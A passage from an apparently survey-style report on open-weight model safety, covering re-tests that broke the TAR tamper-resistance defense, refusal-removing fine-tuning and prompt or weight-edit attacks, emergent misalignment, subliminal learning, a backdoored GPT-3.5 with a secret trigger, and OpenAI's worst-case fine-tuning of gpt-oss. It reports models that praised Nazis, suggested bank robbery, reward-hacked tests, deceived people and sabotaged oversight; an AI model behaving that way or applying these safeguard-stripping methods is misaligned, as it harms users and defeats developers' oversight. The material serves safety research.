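Protection against one attack did not always extend to another. An earlier version of TAR did not include a certain two-stage attack in training, and that attack brought the model's WMDP-Bio score back to 58.7%. After the developers added a short form of the attack to the inner loop, the full attack brought the score to only 29.7%. Developers can therefore fix a weakness this way only after they have found it.

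### Small changes in the test

Four months after TAR appeared, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three attacks from the TAR paper using its original code. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% on WMDP-Bio. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training data. The originally reported scores fell within the range they observed, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, so an attacker would only have had to rerun an attack a few times to get a much higher score.

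Tamirisa and colleagues found that the software that shuffled the data had ignored their random seeds, so the attacks in their tests used data orders that had already been used in the inner loop of training. With this fault corrected, TAR still resisted nearly all attacks for 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps varied with the data order. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

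Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR works when it does. In the first few steps of an attack, the gradients are so large that the updates ruin the model. The attack became much more reliable with a learning-rate schedule that avoided this. Attacks also succeeded more consistently with a standard training program than with the custom one used in the original tests. Fine-tuning on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored the WMDP-Bio score, which suggests that the knowledge had remained in the weights.

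One failure involved no change to the weights. The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the usual format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full written answers, it scored above 45%. A more varied behavioral test would have found this gap in coverage. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to biology text in the data meant to preserve general ability, and released a second model trained without it. That model passed the chat-format test but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

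Qi and colleagues then ran both models on a wider set of tests. All scores are percentages except those for conversation.

| Test | Original Llama | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
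| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

MMLU, the measure of general ability in the original experiment, barely reflected the near-total loss of mathematics. The last row shows that training the model to withhold hazardous biology also made it more willing to answer other harmful requests, perhaps because it had partly forgotten its earlier refusal training.

The first report also made TAR look stronger by averaging its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that these broke the defense. If 26 attacks leave a score at 30% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 32.5%, but an attacker will use one of the two that work.

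### Steps and learning rates

The comparison by Che and colleagues seems to support the original claim, since TAR held the WMDP-Bio score to 36% under the most effective tampering. But their longest fine-tuning run took 50 steps, too few to contradict Qi and colleagues' results at 1,000. Both groups found that the model had become less useful, but Che and colleagues measured a far lower MT-Bench conversation score, 1.2 out of 10 against Qi and colleagues' 5.3. The groups graded differently, as their scores for the original Llama show (7.8 against 6.8), and Che and colleagues had trained all but one of their TAR models themselves.

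Rosati and colleagues tested TAR and eight other unlearning methods at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, 0.000001, TAR's score was only 30.7% when its run ended after 510 steps. The others had reached between 44% and 61% by the end of their runs, so TAR looked clearly the strongest. At 0.00001, TAR reached 63.8% after about 66 steps. Most of the others needed only 20 to 45 steps, so TAR still slowed the attack, but not by much.

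A step at a low learning rate moves the weights less, so the number of steps means little without the rate. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can have moved the weights. At the three middle rates, TAR's score passed 60% when this product was between 0.00061 and 0.00066. The run at the lowest rate stopped at 0.00051, so it may have ended too early to pass 60%. The measure is not exact, since RMU needed a larger product at the lowest rate than at the next one up, but without checking it a tester can easily mistake a short run for a strong defense.

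The kind of data probably matters too. The attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated and tested mostly used biology text, while Rosati and colleagues used exam-style questions.

### Wider searches and cheaper attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that results would depend less on a tester's choice of settings. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers while the model lost no more than a tenth of its exam score. Without the limit on lost exam score, the search can pick settings that damage the model so much that an attacker would be left with a poor assistant. On Qwen3-8B, the settings that scored as most harmful under full fine-tuning lowered exam accuracy from 59% to 18%.

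Five of the 21 models had extra defenses. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88, for the undefended Llama model, to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general exam, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested form, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models, and none reliably resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After its settings were tuned, Booster reduced the harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under a strong attack, the same models still scored at least 0.82. In a first trial of larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct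 was no safer, scoring 0.93 after a fine-tuning attack that took the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83.

Researchers disagree about how to count a model that an attack has ruined. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and compute:

score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. A model's overall result combines both measures over the whole attack, so a model that becomes useless scores low even if it gets the hazardous questions wrong. TAR came last of 11 models, with 0.145 compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer.

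Like Rosati and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues accept this kind of collapse because they see keeping the model useful after an attack as the attacker's problem. This makes sense when the person fine-tuning the model wants to misuse it. But a hospital that unknowingly includes a few hazardous papers in its training data could end up with a ruined model too, a risk Tamirisa and colleagues warn of. The two cases need separate tests, one with hazardous data and one with ordinary customers' data.

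Casper and colleagues review the field and find that papers introducing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers test the same defenses, the best ones last only around several hundred steps, usually with a large loss of general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider range of attacks might help, since methods such as TAR simulate only a narrow class.

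Even several hundred steps may overstate the protection, because some attacks require no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a newer defense that tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general abilities. They used both defenses to preserve refusals rather than remove knowledge. One attack edits the weights directly to weaken refusal, and the other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. On one set of harmful requests, the weight edit raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with no defense.

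Kuo and colleagues count a request as answered if any of 96 settings works, so these figures apply to an attacker willing to try them all. With only ten settings, chosen using separate requests, the shares were still 70% for SEAM and 15% for TAR. TAR's advantage is less certain on HarmBench, another set of requests, for which the paper gives conflicting figures of 33% and 77%. Kuo and colleagues propose adding the weight edit to the defender's training, which lowered the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%.

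Most models learned plenty of harmful material in their main training, so an attacker may only need to stop them from refusing. Defenses against fine-tuning, however, are built on the assumption that the attacker has to teach the model something. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes more broadly that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. It tests three models, including one with safety built into its main training and one with a self-destructing safeguard, and finds that manipulating prompts or internal activations substantially increases harmful answers. It recommends testing for attacks through prompts, activations and weights before release.

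### What a claim of resistance has to state

Safe ratings are useful because they are specific, even though any safe can be opened with enough time and equipment. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model likewise has to specify the tools and the time. "Fine-tuning" is too broad a term for the tools, because LoRA broke a defense that had survived many runs of full fine-tuning. The claim should specify which methods and kinds of data it covers, and whether it also covers pruning, rounding and direct edits to weights or activations. The training budget should include the number of steps, the learning rate and the amount of data, because none of these alone measures how much training took place.

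To support a claim, testers also have to report how hard they searched for attacks. Each attack gives only a lower bound on R(θ, B), so a failed attack is weak evidence unless the testers searched seriously for a better one. They should report how many settings and random seeds they tried, and give the worst result as well as the average. Qi and colleagues add that some attacks should target the specific defense. They point to research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, where published defenses have repeatedly failed for a decade against slightly adapted attacks.

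Finally, the claim has to include how much general ability the model retains before and after an attack. TAR's results in mathematics show that one exam is not enough to measure this.

A claim for TAR that met these conditions might be that 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, raised the WMDP-Bio score to 35% on average. It would also include the findings that some runs of 1,000 steps passed 60%, as did about 66 steps of training on exam-style questions, and that the second released model had lost nearly all its ability in school mathematics. This is much less impressive than resistance to 5,000 steps, but a developer could use it to judge when the defense might help.

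### The case for raising the cost

Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance raises the initial effort an attack requires, but that attackers can eventually get around it, so it should supplement other measures. Even a modest barrier could stop people who lack the skill or patience to search for settings that work. It could also prevent accidents, since a safeguard that breaks under a determined attack may survive a customer's ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues agree that protection against such milder changes would be real progress, as long as developers say that this is all they offer. Developers also have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and Tamirisa and colleagues note that a company may fail to meet that standard if anyone can easily adapt its model for serious harm.

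The computing for these attacks costs little, at least for models of the size in these experiments. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered models cost about $200. At that price, 500 steps would cost about $10. Larger models cost more per step, but the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps grows with model size. For now, the main barrier is the skill and effort needed to find an attack that works.

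That barrier is also weaker than the comparison with a safe suggests because, as with filtered models, once someone uploads a copy without the safeguard, anyone can use it. Making modification harder therefore helps mainly against accidents and against people who would have to do the work themselves, and only while no modified copy is easy to find. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the defense degrades the model for ordinary users. TAR removes most of a model's mathematical ability, which is too much to lose for a delay that a capable attacker can overcome for a few dollars. A method that gave the same delay while lowering general test scores by one or two points would be worth adding to an open-weight release.

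## Further training that changes behavior no one set out to change

A model can lose its safeguards without anyone attacking it. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions better, write code or imitate another model can also change how it behaves on subjects absent from the training data.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday questions and tasks with helpful answers, which developers use to make models better at following instructions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how a single pass through such data affects a model's refusals. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

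| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the instruction a developer puts before a user's messages. Someone who wants to remove refusals can do so far more thoroughly by training on a few harmful examples, but the increases in the table occurred without bad intent. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may overwrite the earlier safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may make the model less likely to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

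Mixing examples of refusals into the customer's data helps only partly. Adding 500 such examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times its rate before training. Adding 1,000 brought no further improvement.

Two years later, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on either Dolly or an equally large part of Alpaca (14,624 questions and answers each). They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested the model after each of five passes through the data, using the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, two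 Llama-3.2-1B models trained for four passes through Dolly, with the same settings but different seeds, fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

Some of this variation comes from the test itself, because a model samples its words at random. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on each model, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model responded to a request for abuse of Asian students with a rebuke in one run and xenophobic text in another. A developer who trains once and tests once could easily mistake a lucky result for evidence that a safety measure worked.

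Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the same training questions. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. The damage seems to come mainly from new content or a new style in the data, and much less from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

### Bad advice on one subject and harmful answers on others

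Weaker refusals matter when a user asks for something harmful, but fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior on topics unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

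In one control, models were trained on much the same insecure code, but the users in the data said they wanted it for teaching. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in these models. The flaws in the code therefore did not seem to cause the effect on their own. It depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same pattern in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions per field with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. After learning bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money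 by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training responded similarly, so the effect is not just a loss of learned refusals.

How often fine-tuned models give misaligned answers depends on the model and the data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which models fine-tuned on risky advice gave misaligned answers 49% of the time on the subject of the training and 41% of the time on other subjects.

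Reinforcement learning can produce the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on other subjects. A reward is a single number, so the model cannot have copied a malicious style from example texts. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

Few developers would reward wrong advice on purpose, but many reward code that passes automatic tests, and models sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment in a model that learned reward hacking on real coding tasks, but it deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more often. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic met the problem in its own training, where researchers found a model that still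 misbehaved in some contexts after later training on human feedback. The company has since used inoculation prompting, a preventive method, in the reinforcement learning of its production models.

### Signs in the weights before the training

To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Its strength could also be used to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes rose before any bad answers appeared in the tests.

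*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web pages from an open training corpus for text related to these features turned up many stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model had already learned what malicious characters are like in its main training, and a little fine-tuning on bad advice brings that out, much as one training step connected the unused detector in the toy network.

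If so, the weights before fine-tuning should contain some sign of what will happen. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterward. A developer might eventually use this to screen a model before releasing it for customers to train, but the evidence so far comes from experiments with datasets known to be harmful.

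In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment, and at first it vanished after 40 safe examples and did not return when they trained on the risky data again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of training on insecure code. How easily the misalignment can be reversed probably depends on details of the data, such as answer length, that seem unrelated to safety.

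### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Developers have tried three main ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behavior, then leaves it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling the model during training that it is a malicious, evil assistant substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings.

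All three methods appear to work on the usual test questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment often comes back when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

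Mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations had a larger effect. With 20% insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt asked for the same answers as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. Training on 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code did not remove this effect. Betley and colleagues' teaching control had seemed not to cause misalignment, but GPT-4.1 trained on it became misaligned when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

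Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. Prompts that resemble the inoculation instruction can trigger misalignment even if they mean the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues saw less of this when the model trained on text it had generated itself, or on answers that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both properties, so its models may be less affected than those in the experiments. *Inoculation Midtraining* inoculates the model in an earlier training stage, which lowered misalignment outside the subject of the fine-tuning from 41% to 17%. Inoculation prompting did about as well outside that subject and better within it.

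Test results for a fine-tuned model can therefore fall short of a guarantee in two ways. The model's behavior has changed since the original tests, and new tests may miss the change unless they include prompts that resemble the new training data. A developer who knows that data can write such prompts, but a company that buys the finished model usually can't.

### Training on another model's outputs

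Even complete knowledge of the training data may not be enough to predict how further training will change a model's behavior. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from outputs unrelated to those traits, and called this *subliminal learning*.

In their best-known experiment, a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. The student is the same model without the system prompt, trained only on those numbers. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher prompted to love cats. The original model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of answers, and the student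 did so in 91.1%. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt did so in 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behavior can pass between models in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. Reading the training data would not reveal the misalignment, since the data contain only acceptable numbers.

The transfer mostly fails if the student starts from a different model than the teacher. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in one main direction, which changes its opinion of cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student with the same internal structure can best reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it fond of cats. In another model, the direction that represents cats affects the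 numbers differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that teacher and student must share the structure that turns a bias into a pattern of numbers, and notes that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the signal.

### The theorem for one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the case in which teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher has changed its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs the student will imitate. Those outputs then differ between teacher and student by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step with learning rate η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

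δ = η · JᵀJΔ

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction unless that change has no effect on the imitated outputs. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that reduced some loss, then to first order the student's step reduces the same loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any inputs on which the student imitates the teacher, including inputs unrelated to what the teacher learned.

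The one-unit network shows how this works if it has two outputs, a · max(0, w · x) for a task and b · max(0, w · x) for something irrelevant, with a and b held fixed. With a = b = w = 1 and x = 1, both outputs are 1. A teacher learns the task by raising w to 1.2, which also raises the irrelevant output to 1.2. A student with the same starting weights trains only to match the teacher's irrelevant output. At a learning rate of 0.1, its first step raises w to 1.02, which also moves its task output toward the teacher's. A second student has the same initial task output and the same training target, but it starts with b = −1, so its irrelevant output is −1. Its first step lowers w to 0.78 to bring that output closer to 1.2, which moves its task output away from the teacher's.

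The theorem covers only the first step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that the derivatives change as the student moves, so later steps may not follow the teacher. In their experiments with small networks, students did better as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, but worse once it had moved very far.

### Learning to read digits from noise

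Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits with the first ten, which changed the extra outputs only because the two sets shared hidden layers. They then trained the student to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without using digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs.

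Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. In a different setup, Li and colleagues found that a student reached 75.16% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% when it had different ones. The student still reached 73.11% when only the shared layers could change, but it stayed at chance when only the weights leading to the extra outputs could change.

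Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's explanation holds beyond the first step. At each step, they compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78% of steps. Removing this small agreement from every step reduced accuracy to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This isn't a practical defense because it requires knowing the trait in advance. Liminal training, a proposed defense that doesn't require this knowledge, lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

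In Li and colleagues' experiments, both students would have scored about 10% on digits before training. Both then received the same kind of training from the teacher, with no digits in it, but one learned to recognize most digits while the other learned nothing useful. An evaluator would normally look at test scores and training examples, but even reading every example would not have been enough to predict this difference without knowing where each student's weights came from.

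The two students' outputs differed on some inputs at the start, so the students were not functionally equivalent. But the theorem depends on the weights as well as the function. The inner product above is a sum with one term for each weight, and rescaling the student's hidden units multiplies these terms by different factors without changing its function. The sum can then be negative, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

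In language models, subliminal learning is less dependable than the result for cats suggests. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and that with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate ranks. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Blank and colleagues saw traits pass between models only under low-rank training, and with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. The risk is therefore greatest for someone who distills between related models with LoRA, and may be small for a company that trains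 all its weights. In both cases, the outcome depends on the starting weights and the training method as well as the data.

### Testing again after each update

Testing a model again after every change is a good solution for a developer's own updates, because the developer can test the new weights before users get them. The developer can notice that training on car advice has changed the model's views on bank robbery without understanding why.

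A fine-tuning service can also check customers' models before releasing them. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the log showed that, before they could use the model, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes checking it against its usage policies. Unlike the open-weight models, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. OpenAI may have added other safeguards that outsiders cannot see. The check did not catch everything, since some of the fine-tuned model's hateful replies, including a death threat, were worse than any from the original.

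Retesting catches only the changes that the test can detect. The nine-point spread between random seeds means that one run can miss a moderate loss of safety, so a developer needs to test the same model repeatedly. Conditional misalignment is harder to catch, because repeating the same questions would not reveal it. Someone who wants to deceive the tester can make this problem severe. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests in their plain form, and to 63.3% when the requests included a secret trigger. The fish recipes produced a milder form of this conditional behavior without anyone intending it. Checking internal features such as the toxic persona could help, because it does not rely entirely on finding the right question.

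The reply does not work for a model that other people have downloaded, because the original developer never sees their versions. The person who fine-tunes the model could run the tests, but Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't know that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. A hospital or a small software company that trains a model on its own documents will probably test whether the model does the job, but has no obvious reason to test whether it now helps with fraud.

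A certificate based on behavioral tests expires at the model's next update, because the old results are only a guide to what a new test might find. Results vary between random seeds, so they don't even carry over to a second run of the same training. Retesting is a small burden when the test is automatic and has a few hundred questions. Tests that need experts or long trials with users take much more time, and a company that updates its model every few weeks may have replaced it before the tests are finished.

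## Two open-weight releases: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model can't retest the versions other people make, but before release it can try to make the most dangerous ones itself. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, released in August 2025. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead removed hacking material from the training data. It reported how well the resulting model could still hack, but apparently didn't test how much hacking ability further training would restore.

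### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. Other developers of open-weight models commonly estimated harm by reporting how often their models refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

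They assumed an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but who knows how to train models, can collect data on the harmful subject, and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This budget, the B in R(θ, B), is far larger than in most academic experiments, where even 10,000 training steps may cost only a few hundred dollars.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to remove its refusals and to make it more skilled in biology and cybersecurity. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and still did well on general tests. To add skill, they used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions,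 in which the player has to break into a program or system to find hidden text. They did not try to improve the model at AI research, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a worrying level for extra training to matter.

OpenAI judges such results against a threshold it calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

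### Large gains in biology and small ones in hacking

The released and modified versions differed most on a test of long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A careful evaluator would have recognized that the zero came from refusals, but could not have told from it how much relevant knowledge the model contained.

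Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
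| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at this weakness. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

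Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Removing refusals is cheap, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars could probably have achieved a good part of the improvement.

Fine-tuning did little to improve cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level competition exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either, and the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it 74% of the time. Most of its mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks.

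Wallace and colleagues also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several proposed actions, but no method added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to avoid notice on a live system probably couldn't.

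### The decision to publish gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either subject tested, even with OpenAI's best training methods. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as high or nearly as high. According to Wallace and colleagues, these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

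The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold. It would not be enough on its own, since OpenAI can monitor o3's users and withdraw the model, but can do neither with gpt-oss. The margin below the threshold was also small in biology. In July 2025, a month before gpt-oss was released, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in that field.

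Reducing the biology in gpt-oss's training data seems to have contributed little to safety. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous documents and roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After the same training to stop refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The comparison is better evidence about halving data than about removing it, because o4-mini may have had a similar filter for hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect by removing nearly everything their filter flagged.

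Wallace and colleagues find this result somewhat reassuring, since an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they also list putting the removed documents back as one thing that could raise the model's capability, and they did not test it.

Most of the other limits they admit also mean they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with a simple browser or terminal, although earlier research had improved results by dividing work among several agents. The tests mostly used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some had margins of error several points wide. A million-dollar attack by the model's own developer gives a much better estimate of R(θ, B) than a few cheap attacks, but that estimate is still a lower bound.

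### The data that Moonshot removed

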